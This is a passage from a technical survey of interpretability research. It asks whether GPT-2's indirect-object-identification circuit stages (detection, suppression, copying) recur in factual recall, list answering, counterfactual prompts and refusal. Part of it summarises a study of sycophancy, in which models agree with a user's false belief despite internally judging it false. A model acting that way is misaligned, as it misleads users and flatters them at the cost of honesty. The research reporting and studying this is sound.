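Merullo and colleagues then forced the three S-inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, to test whether these heads would help.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

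The intervention introduced no new mistakes, and the movers changed as the IOI account predicts. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the answer roughly tripled.

The rise in accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because the intervention supplied information that the model had failed to compute. The researchers knew which two colours were wrong, and ruling out two of the three options identifies the answer. The result for the negative mover is the weakest evidence about stages. That head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours lowers their scores directly.

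The change in the movers is stronger evidence because it shows that the S-inhibition heads can steer them on prompts whose wording and structure differ from those of IOI. But in the unmodified model, the S-inhibition heads gave no useful signal, and the content gatherers did the selecting. The suppression stage was therefore available on the colour task, but the model didn't use it to find the answer. The researchers also set the attention of the S-inhibition heads by hand, which bypassed detection, so the intervention tests the link from suppression to copying but not the link from detection to suppression.

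Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model doesn't use these heads itself because the information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have finished determining which object is in question by the time the S-inhibition heads act. They suggest that larger models may avoid this problem by having similar heads in later layers.

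A researcher could run a similar experiment on recall by forcing the S-inhibition heads to attend to "Italy" in the prompt "France and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of France is". If the mover heads then attended less to "Italy" and the score of "Rome" fell, the suppression stage would be available in recall. To show that the model normally uses it, the researcher would also have to find that the S-inhibition heads attend to "Italy" without being forced, and that ablating them makes "Rome" more likely.

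### The heads that recall capital cities

Merullo and colleagues built their World Capitals test from 200 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is". The two prompts in each pair named different countries. They kept only countries whose name and capital are each a single token, which left 47. They expected the IOI movers to reappear because Geva and colleagues had described attention heads that extract an attribute from the subject.

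Path patching to the output identified seven heads that attend to the country and raise the score of its capital: 14.7, 15.0, 16.2, 19.15, 20.6, 20.12 and 21.12. Four of these (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are also movers in both IOI and the colour task. Heads 15.14 and 17.4, which are movers in the other tasks, also contributed, but less. The circuit consists of the seven heads and nine MLPs, so it shares 4 of its 16 components (25%) with the other two tasks.

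Head 14.7, one of the heads outside the overlap, also appears in the circuit Yao and colleagues found for official languages. Recall seems to combine some general mover heads with more specialized ones.

The largest effect on the movers came through their values at the country's position, whereas in IOI it came through their queries. Those values depended mostly on early MLPs, especially the first, which agrees with Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment.

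However, this test was unlikely to find a suppression stage, because the template mentions only one country, so no other country competes for the movers' attention. The absence of a link from suppression to the movers' queries is therefore not evidence that recall lacks such a stage when the prompt mentions two countries.

It is also unclear whether the four shared heads do the same job in both tasks. If the early MLPs have already added "Paris" to the vector at "France", the heads could copy what they read, as in IOI. Or their OV matrices might convert country information into a capital.

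A researcher could test whether a head copies the capital or helps look it up by giving its OV matrix the vector for "France" from before and after the MLPs have enriched it. If the head turns the first vector into "France" and the second into "Paris", it is probably copying. If it turns both into "Paris", it performs at least part of the lookup.

### What to compare an overlap with

Merullo and colleagues describe the overlap with World Capitals as significant in one appendix, but in another they say that preliminary work on capitals and other tasks found "virtually no overlap" with the IOI circuit. The preliminary work did not trace the full circuits, which may explain the difference. Their search for the IOI circuit considered only attention heads, so none of the nine MLPs in the World Capitals circuit could have counted as shared, however similar the two mechanisms were.

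A third task, Greater Than, provides a baseline. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to continue with a number above 32. MLPs do most of the comparison, and Merullo and colleagues expected the circuit to share little with the IOI circuit. They found 18 components in the Greater Than circuit, three of which also belong to the IOI circuit.

The shares look different when the comparison covers only each task's own attention heads:

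| Task | Overlap with IOI as reported | Share of the task's heads also in IOI | Role of the shared heads in IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | Detecting and moving |
| World Capitals | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | Moving |
| Greater Than | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | Detecting |

In total, recall shares only one more component with IOI than Greater Than does, which is too small a difference to support a claim about the whole circuit. The evidence for the movers is better, because all four shared heads act at the same step and have a large effect on the answer.

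The three heads that Greater Than shares with IOI are induction heads, which respond to the repeated "17". Similar overlap could mislead tests of detection in recall, because a prompt that mentions France twice will probably activate induction heads whether or not the model needs the repetition to find Paris. An unrelated task with the same amount of repetition would show how much of the overlap comes from the template alone.

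Chance provides another baseline. If two circuits contain K₁ and K₂ heads out of N, and the choice of heads is random, the expected number in common is

K₁ × K₂ / N

Four of the seven recall heads are also in the IOI circuit, which has 29 heads at the 2% cutoff. Seven heads drawn at random from all 384 would share an average of 7 × 29 / 384 ≈ 0.5 with the circuit. This baseline is too low because the recall heads all lie between layers 14 and 21, where movers are common. Drawing only from the 128 heads in those layers would give an average of 7 × 29 / 128 ≈ 1.6, even if all 29 IOI heads lay there. The overlap is still higher than expected, but by a much smaller margin.

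Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure overlap exactly, because researchers lack a well-defined rule for which components belong in a circuit.

### Different heads with the same role

The overlap between IOI and the colour task shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in each task. Five heads appeared in both lists for GPT-2 large, but none did for GPT-2 XL.

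They then examined what the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did on the colour task. Four still acted as movers and one as a negative mover, although none was among the ten most important heads for colours. Many of the heads important for colours were also movers. The lack of overlap in important heads therefore suggests no component reuse in GPT-2 XL, but the heads' behaviour shows substantial role reuse. This analysis covers only heads that write to the output, so it does not show whether the middle stage is the same in both tasks.

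A larger model has more heads that can fill each role, and a task may rely on any of them, so finding no common heads between IOI and recall in a large model would be weak evidence against shared roles. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) makes a related argument about contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly had some heads in common, and the effect of those heads transferred between relations. The paper therefore recommends testing whether the heads for one task are functionally isolated from another task, rather than whether the two lists of heads match.

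Conversely, a head shared between tasks can do different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads whose output represents the task the model is doing. When prompts expressed the same task in different styles, an average of 73% of these heads were shared, and the shared heads produced the same outputs. Similar knowledge-retrieval tasks also shared many heads, but heads that recurred in different tasks often produced different outputs in each.

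Recall therefore needs to be compared with the right task. If recalling capitals and recalling official languages share most of their heads, that may reflect a mechanism for retrieving facts and have nothing to do with IOI. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) finds that when a head serves more than one task, both the facts it responds to and the way its output affects later components can change. A mover could respond to the right name in IOI and the right country in recall, but still play a different role in each if its output goes straight to the answer in IOI and through an MLP in recall.

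### Circuits that harm every task

Two tasks may also share components because almost every task needs them, the problem that Vaidyanathan and colleagues' "net" score addresses. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this with two measures, consistency and specificity. They studied five models of up to four billion parameters on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

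They used two automatic methods to rank the model's heads and MLPs. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching a component from gradients averaged between the original and counterfactual prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that follows special rules for passing credit back through the network. For each example, they selected the top 10% of components. The circuit for a task consisted of every component selected in at least half of its examples.

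Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Median consistency was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so examples of the same task mostly use the same components.

Specificity compares the harm from removing a task's own circuit with the harm from removing the circuits of other tasks. If D(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, then

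specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

The average gap between the harm from removing a task's own circuit and the harm from removing another task's circuit was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For example, removing the addition circuit might harm IOI about as much as removing the IOI circuit. Replacing components with averages instead of zeros changed the gaps only slightly, to 1.6 points with EAP-IG and 6.9 with RelP.

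If removing the IOI circuit lowered accuracy on capitals by 40 points, but removing the addition circuit lowered it just as much, the drop would be no evidence of a special link with IOI.

Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The figure of 25 of 32 for IOI and the colour task is the same ratio. Two random circuits, each containing 10% of a model's components, would score about 0.05. Circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks scored 0.56 on average, but the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task scored only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

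Using one method for both IOI and recall avoids this problem but creates another, because a method biased towards certain components will find them in every task. EAP-IG found identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic in the two Gemma 2 models. The IOI circuit was 95% MLPs, so it could hardly represent a sequence of attention heads that detect, suppress and copy. With RelP, attention heads made up 81% of the IOI circuit in one model and 73% in the other.

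### Whether this undermines the overlap in GPT-2 medium

Li and Subramani point out that Merullo and colleagues, among others, treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. This criticism is fair for the 78% figure on its own. It is weaker against the rest of Merullo and colleagues' study, because Greater Than shared few heads with IOI and the repair experiment changed the mover heads as predicted.

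Much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found also comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. The IOI circuit in that model has roughly 60 components, including about 39 attention heads, but only three heads were common to every task. Comparing attention heads separately from MLPs might therefore reveal differences that are not visible in the overall score.

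The three common heads also show how easily a broad role can fit several tasks. One mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text. Another, 15.18, sends 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, 34% to the digits in addition, and 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic. From its attention alone, one could describe 15.18 as collecting the candidates in each task. That description would probably also fit attention to a country in a recall prompt, but it does not specify what the head writes or whether its output selects the answer.

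Dividing the MLPs into individual neurons made the circuits much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. But consistency fell to about 4%, because different examples of the same task used different neurons. The gain in specificity did not extend to IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

A further test on Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts did not hurt performance, but removing the most important features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

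The same problem may be worse for factual recall, since "France" and "Japan" require different stored facts. A search for individual units that recur across countries could find how the model handles "The capital of" but miss how it retrieves any particular capital. A search for whole heads and MLPs would recover more shared structure but might include components that every task needs. Li and Subramani did not test this kind of simple recall. Their science questions require knowledge, but the prompt lists the possible answers and the model only has to name the right option.

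### Four criteria for calling a circuit shared

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, sets out explicit requirements for a shared circuit. The study compares sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, with judging whether a separate statement is true or false, which Pandey calls factual lying. It covers twelve models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A head has to meet four criteria:

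1. It ranks among the most important heads in both tasks, using separate sets of facts.
2. Its outputs in the two tasks point in more similar directions than expected by chance.
3. Patching confirms that it has a causal effect.
4. It affects the model's behaviour.

The importance ranking orders heads by how much their average output changes between prompts with a true claim and prompts with a false one. Pandey compared the top K heads, where K is the square root of the total number of heads, N, rounded up. The overlap expected by chance, K²/N, is therefore about one head in every model.

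In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads (87%) were the same in both tasks, about 12 times the overlap expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the top 72 were the same, a smaller fraction (79%) but about 56 times chance. The multiple rises with model size because K, the number of top heads compared, grows while the overlap expected by chance stays near one head. Pandey therefore also reports the fraction of heads shared and, in eight models, compares the overlap with random relabellings of heads within each layer. The relabelling controls for overlap that arises only because both tasks use the same layers.

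Pandey's control tasks suggest that chance is too low a baseline for judging head overlap. When Pandey replaced factual lying in Gemma-2-2B with question answering that still required a judgement of correctness, the overlap with sycophancy stayed at 13 of 15 heads. When the question answering did not require that judgement, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic shared four to seven times as many heads as chance predicts. An overlap of five times chance between factual recall and IOI could therefore be no greater than the overlap between unrelated tasks.

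The second criterion distinguishes whether two tasks use the same components from whether those components play the same role in both. Opinion tasks, which have no factual answer, used many of the same heads as sycophancy and factual lying, but their direction in the model's activations was nearly perpendicular to the one for those tasks. Silencing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree with opinions and Llama-3.3-70B less likely. Pandey therefore does not claim that these heads play one consistent role in opinion tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, 8 of the top 15 heads were shared, but their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. Heads in the first layer dominated both rankings because their outputs were so large.

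The importance ranking can also give different results from patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of 32 heads were shared under the importance ranking, but only 3 of 15 were shared when Pandey ranked heads by the effect of patching each one. The third criterion is therefore necessary, and comparing a list of active heads for IOI with one for recall would not be enough.

Pandey also tested the connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B. Across 275 connections, the effects on sycophancy and on factual lying had a correlation of 0.993. This is closer to evidence for stage transfer than a list of heads is, because it concerns how components act on one another. However, a few strong connections could account for most of the correlation, and two connections can have equally large effects while carrying different information.

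The fourth criterion is less settled. Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to the user, not what it knows. But the accuracy result also means that the model does not need these heads to judge facts, even though they rank highly on that task. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads with averages had no clear effect on sycophancy. Pandey attributes this to redundancy and relies on other interventions, including patching, for the causal claim. That explanation is plausible, but a criterion for behaviour needs a definition of what result would count as failure.

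The first and third criteria support the four shared movers in IOI and World Capitals, because path patching found these heads important in both tasks. The second criterion needs some adaptation, because a head that writes "Mary" in one task and "Paris" in the other should have different output directions even if it copies in the same way. The test should therefore compare what the head reads with what it writes. For the fourth, a researcher could ablate the four heads, along with just enough backup heads to prevent others from taking over, and measure performance on IOI, capitals and Greater Than. If performance fell on IOI and capitals but not on Greater Than, the result would support a mover stage common to the first two tasks, but it would not establish that recall includes detection or suppression.

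## Evidence on whether factual recall has a suppression stage

The heads that IOI shares with the recall of capital cities are movers, so the overlap does not test the circuit's middle stage, S-inhibition. The analogy depends most on that stage, because many tasks need heads that find something in the prompt and heads that move it. IOI differs in that its S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from a wrong candidate. If factual recall has no counterpart to these heads, saying that it has "the same stages" would mean little more than that attention heads find information and move it.

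Researchers have used the word "suppression" for at least six things, in IOI and in tasks that involve stored facts.

| What the model suppresses | Route | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name in IOI | Attention, by changing the movers' queries | Detection of the repeat |
| A token from the prompt that the model is about to predict (copy suppression) | Logits | The prediction itself |
| Answers already given in a list | Logits, as far as anyone has tested | The earlier answers, and perhaps the model's prediction of them |
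| A stated answer that contradicts a known fact | Logits | Probably the model's prediction of the stated answer, whether true or false |
| A word that the instructions forbid | Logits | Partly the instruction, partly the model's prediction of the word |
| Declining to answer | Inhibition of some internal features by others | Recognition of the subject |

Lv and colleagues found a late process that shifts probability from the answer to common words. The table omits this process because it has no particular target.

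### Copy suppression on ordinary text

Copy suppression is the best understood of these mechanisms, because McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on general web text instead of a single template. They sampled from the 5% of cases in which the head most improved the model's predictions. In 80% of the sample, the same prompt token was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

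The head's weights support the same description. McDougall and colleagues passed each token in the vocabulary through the OV matrix, and for 84.70% of them the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They then compared a query representing the prediction of each token with keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token's own key.

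The estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect comes from an ablation that removes everything else the head does. The ablation keeps only the output that comes from the 5% of prompt tokens the model predicts most strongly at that point, and only the part of that output that lowers the attended token's score. McDougall and colleagues measured how far this shifted the model's output probabilities, divided that by the shift from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, and subtracted the result from one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar calculation for paths.

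McDougall and colleagues could explain 95.2% of the head's effect when they restricted only where it reads from, but 81.1% when they restricted only what it writes, so most of the unexplained part concerns the head's output. These percentages also don't measure how strongly the head will act in a given context, which the researchers could not predict.

In IOI, S-inhibition happens before the name movers copy the name, and copy suppression happens after. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it. McDougall and colleagues found that these two heads account for 39% of the compensation by later components when the name movers are removed.

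Copy suppression can act only on tokens that appear in the prompt. Given "The capital of France is", it can suppress "France", as heads 10.7 and 11.10 appear to do in Lv and colleagues' experiments, but not "Lyon", however strongly the model predicts it, because there is no "Lyon" token for the head to attend to. If recall has a stage that rules out rival answers retrieved from memory, some other mechanism must carry it out.

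Finding copy suppression in a task also does not show that the task resembles IOI. McDougall and colleagues compared heads in several model families on IOI and on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads that suppressed the correct name in IOI also tended to suppress the correct continuation of the repeated sequence. They concluded that two effects that had seemed task-specific came from the same general mechanism. The mechanism was weaker in the larger models they examined, Llama-2 7B and 13B.

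### Listing several answers

Suppression has a clearer use when a question has several answers. A model asked for three Chinese cities that has already answered "Beijing" must name two more without repeating it. Yan and Jia describe two ways it could do this. In the first, modelled on IOI, some heads would identify the answers already given and change the attention of later heads so that the later heads no longer promoted those answers. In the second, the model would promote every answer at every step, and copy suppression would then lower the scores of those already given. Their study is therefore close to a direct test of the analogy between IOI and factual recall.

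One study prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with requests such as "List three cities from China" and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct.

| Task | Subjects | All correct, Llama | All correct, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

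Yan and Jia then converted the output of each attention layer and MLP at the last position into vocabulary scores, just before the model gave its first, second and third answers. In the middle layers, attention mostly raised the score of the subject, such as "China". From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including answers the model had already given. Suppression began at about layer 28 of 32, where attention started to lower the score of the first answer when the model was choosing the second, and the scores of the first two when it was choosing the third. The MLPs also began to lower the scores of earlier answers at about the same depth.

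To find out which tokens cause the suppression, Yan and Jia split each attention layer's output by the token it came from, a method they call Token Lens. The part that came from an earlier answer lowered that answer's score. Each MLP processes only its own position, so to test the MLPs, they blocked the last position from attending to an earlier answer and recorded how the MLPs' output changed. Information from the earlier answer made the late MLPs lower that answer's score further.

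The same information also made the MLPs raise the answers the model had not yet given. Having "Beijing" in the list apparently helps the model recall "Shanghai" as well as avoid "Beijing". A researcher who replaced "Beijing" with an unrelated word would therefore disturb both effects, and could not tell from a fall in the score of "Shanghai" which one mattered.

Yan and Jia also added noise to either the subject or the earlier answers, then restored single components to their normal state. The best restorations raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 in both cases. This confirms that the model needs both the subject and the earlier answers, but it does not distinguish between the two mechanisms, since either mechanism would fail without those tokens.

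### How close the list mechanism comes to IOI

The order of events favours copy suppression. The MLPs keep raising "Beijing" after it has appeared, which they should not do if the model excluded "Beijing" before promoting cities, as in the IOI-like proposal. The treatment of the subject, "China", also favours copy suppression. Attention raises "China" in the middle layers and lowers it from about layer 28, although "China" is neither a repeated token nor an earlier answer. Like "Beijing", it meets the two conditions for copy suppression, because it appears in the prompt and earlier layers have promoted it.

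However, the methods would probably have missed an S-inhibition stage if there was one. Token Lens and the vocabulary scores measure how much a component raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens, but the S-inhibition heads in IOI mainly send later heads a signal about position, which need not lower any name's score. Yan and Jia's evidence shows that suppression acts on the logits. It does not rule out suppression elsewhere, because they did not measure whether earlier answers change the queries of the heads that read the subject.

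To test the attention route, one could run the model on the list that begins with "Beijing" but give the heads that read "China" the queries they have when the list begins with "Shanghai". If the model still avoided "Beijing", it would not need its earlier answer to direct those heads' attention. If it began to repeat "Beijing", the mechanism would look much more like the one in IOI.

It is also unclear what triggers the suppression. It could be copy suppression, or a mechanism that marks every item in the list as used. A list that gave "Chair" as the first Chinese city would distinguish the two. Copy suppression should lower "Chair" only slightly, because the model is unlikely to predict it, while the marking mechanism should lower it as much as "Beijing". Only the marking mechanism would resemble the detection stage of IOI, in which heads register the repeated name whether or not the model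 is about to predict it.

Yan and Jia kept only lists with three correct answers, so they could not check whether suppression is weaker when a model repeats itself. They also used only one prompt template for each model and task, and measured only the first token of each answer. One of their sample lists, of Meryl Streep's films, starts with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. Both titles begin with "The", so measuring that token cannot separate suppression of the first answer from promotion of the second. This problem is less likely to affect the results for cities.

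Yan and Jia also asked whether separate heads carry out recall and suppression. For each head, they compared the scores it gave the subject and the three answers with the average for its layer. They counted the head as promoting if any of these scores was more than one standard deviation above the average, and as suppressing if any was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often did one also tended to do the other, which they took to suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head with a large output will cross both thresholds more often, whatever its function, so the correlation is weak evidence that the same heads carry out both.

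On this evidence, answering in lists involves suppression, but this suppression most resembles what the negative name mover heads do in the IOI circuit, and those heads are not part of the detect, suppress and copy sequence. Yan and Jia's result is therefore evidence that one role from the IOI circuit recurs in recall, and some evidence against its stages recurring there.

### Prompts that contradict a known fact

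Suppression might also help a model recall a fact when the prompt states a false answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick studied this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Pairing every country with every wrong capital gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the false city on 26% of them and with the memorised capital on 43%.

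They ranked attention heads by how much each one raised the memorised capital relative to the false one, and selected head 15.7 as a "memory head". Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 increased the share of false answers to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised ones to 4%. Because the factor is negative, this reverses the head's contribution rather than removing it, so these figures overstate how much the model normally depends on the head. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, increasing memorised answers only to about 50%.

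The ranking cannot show whether a head recalls or suppresses, because adding 1 to "Warsaw" changes the difference between the two answers by the same amount as subtracting 1 from "London". Yu and colleagues found that head 15.7 mostly writes words related to geography, which suggests that it helps retrieve the capital. It also did not control the answers on CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of facts, so it does not seem to be a general switch between memory and the prompt.

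Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, measured the logits of the true and false answers separately. They used 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and GPT-2 small followed the false statement on 96% of them. Two heads supplied about 70% of the attention output that favoured the true answer over the false one. Both attended to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its logit by more than 1 on average, which was more than any other head did. They did not noticeably raise the logit of the true answer, "Apple".

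In factual recall, two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress a false answer given in the prompt are 10.7 and 11.10, which are also the negative name movers of the IOI circuit. Ablating both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share from 4.13% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, making the same change to three other heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues concluded that the factual answer gains mostly from suppression of the false answer, not from heads that promote the fact.

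In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such heads suppress only false answers or any answer the model is about to copy. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads respond only to statements that conflict with the model's knowledge, strengthening them should not reduce accuracy on these prompts. But GPT-2 answered less than 90% of the prompts correctly when the heads' attention was multiplied by five, and less than 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten times the normal attention, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

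Campregher and colleagues therefore favour general copy suppression, and their case for GPT-2 is strong. The multiplied attention is far outside the normal range, but correct answers became steadily less common as the multiplier increased, including at the lower settings. The result also fits what McDougall and colleagues found for head 10.7 on ordinary text.

A second comparison shows that the suppression has little to do with recall. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer is part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is in "Apple A5". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts. On the other prompts, it gave the right answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Making the false answer less likely does not retrieve the true one, so the model must get it from another source, which in many of these prompts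 is the subject's name.

The evidence from Pythia-6.9B is less clear. Some of its heads strongly affected answers of one kind, such as organisations, but had almost no effect on others. Two heads, 18.10 and 24.5, favoured the false answer in some categories and the fact in others, so their average effect was close to zero. A fully general copy-suppression head should not depend this much on the subject matter. Larger models may use several specialised heads, or some of the heads may retrieve facts as well as suppress copies. Campregher and colleagues did not strengthen the heads separately for each category, which could have helped decide between these explanations.

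When a prompt contradicts a fact, GPT-2 uses much of the last part of the IOI circuit. Campregher and colleagues list 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 as the heads that most favour the false answer. The first three are name movers in IOI, and the fourth is a backup name mover. As in IOI, these heads copy an answer stated in the prompt while the negative name movers oppose them, but here the copied answer is false. The overlap arises because the prompt contains an answer to copy. Neither study traced what directs the movers' attention, so it is unclear whether the S-inhibition heads play a part.

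### Instructions that forbid the right answer

In the forbidden fact task, suppression works against recall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully without using a certain word. For example, the model had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without using "California". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one, but the researchers had kept only prompts where the reduction was at least a hundredfold.

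The 7-billion-parameter model was divided into 1,057 components: its attention heads, its MLPs and the initial embedding. Component outputs from a run in which the right answer was forbidden were then inserted into a run in which a wrong answer was forbidden. Inserting the outputs of 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLPs) suppressed the right answer as strongly as inserting all 1,057. The models with 13 and 70 billion parameters needed 36 and 34 components, respectively.

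The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word an average of 19.64% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads, and their OV matrices tended to suppress whatever token they received. They also attended to the forbidden word more when it was the right answer. That fits copy suppression, in which the model's own prediction draws the head's attention. But while the top head gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, another of the ten gave it 0.04%, so that head must work in some other way.

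The detection step was unreliable. The researchers noticed that one head attended to "California" even when the instructions did not forbid it. They forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and changed the opening of the instructions to "You are an obedient assistant from California". The probability of "California" fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the leading answer. Restoring the top suppressing head to its state without the added words raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also restoring four MLPs raised it to 94.3%.

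The added words work much like the extra sentence about Mary in IOI, and the repair is good evidence that suppression affects the answer, but it does not settle whether suppression works by the same route as in IOI. The method measures only what components add directly to the output and holds their effects on one another fixed, so a head that worked by influencing other heads would not have ranked among the 35. The most important head's attention to the forbidden word also did not depend on the word's position, whereas the S-inhibition signal in IOI is mostly about position.

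### Suppressing the refusal to answer

A chat model can also decline to answer. Two studies found internal features that influence whether it does. These features are of the kind that sparse autoencoders extract, and researchers label each one by the text that activates it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and known answers inhibit them. The model therefore gives Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for Michael Batkin, whom it does not recognise. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

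This case matches the order of stages in IOI more closely than the others do, with recognition first, then suppression, then the answer. But the model suppresses refusal rather than a rival answer. Inhibiting refusal allows the model to answer "basketball" but would equally allow "tennis", so another mechanism must choose between them. The tracing method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show whether recognition changes where later heads attend.

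In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that some features in Google's Gemma 2 models respond to names the model knows facts about and others respond to names it does not. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat model more likely to refuse questions it could normally answer. It also interfered with the attention of later heads that normally carry the subject's attributes to the last position.

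The unknown-name features work more like S-inhibition than copy suppression does, because they are an earlier signal that changes what the heads that move information attend to. But S-inhibition redirects attention from one candidate to another, while the unknown-name features reduce attention to the only subject in the question. A closer parallel would need a prompt with two subjects, one of which the model has to ignore.

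### Detecting a repeat without suppressing it

Even in IOI, a model can contain the information for one stage without having the next. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) tracked how the IOI circuit developed across 15 training runs, covering two model families and three sizes. Accuracy first fell below chance, meaning the models favoured the repeated name, and then recovered.

During the fall, Pythia-160M chose the correct name on only 41% of prompts. The study trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a given piece of information in a model's activations. At the second mention of the repeated name, a probe identified the name as a duplicate with 99% accuracy. But a probe reached about 89% on the same model at random initialisation, before any training. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore does not depend on a detection stage learned in training, and the 99%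 alone would be poor evidence for one.

An intervention gives better evidence. The study replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a name that was not a duplicate, and measured the change in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. During the fall, the replacement increased the difference by 0.94, so the repeat had been favouring the wrong name. After the recovery, the same replacement reduced the difference by 4.13, so the repeat now favoured the correct one. Replacing a different token had no effect at either time.

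The S-inhibition heads explain much of the change. They contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers in the trained model, but they did not yet have large measurable effects while accuracy was below chance. Evidence that the model detects repetition therefore doesn't show that it will suppress what is repeated.

The same caution applies to a recall prompt that mentions France twice. A probe would very likely detect the repeat, perhaps even in an untrained model, but a trained model might use the repeat to promote "Paris", whereas IOI requires using it to suppress the repeated name.

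## Evidence from running a circuit on prompts it was not found on

Researchers can test whether one task's circuit is enough to perform another task by running it on the second task's prompts and measuring how much of the model's performance it recovers. Comparing lists of components cannot show this. Running the same test on new templates within one task shows how far an explanation extends beyond the template it came from. The results for IOI are mixed, which affects how much one should conclude from success or failure on factual recall.

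### Repeating both names

The stated IOI algorithm does not determine an answer when the prompt repeats Mary as well as John. When Wang and colleagues tested such prompts, the error rate rose to about 23% and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. They took this as support for their account, since the extra "Mary" should not cause more errors in a model that does not use repetition.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) made almost the same change but emphasized the opposite side of the result. They wrote 200 prompts in each of three formats and scored both GPT-2 small and the original circuit on them.

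| Added text | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
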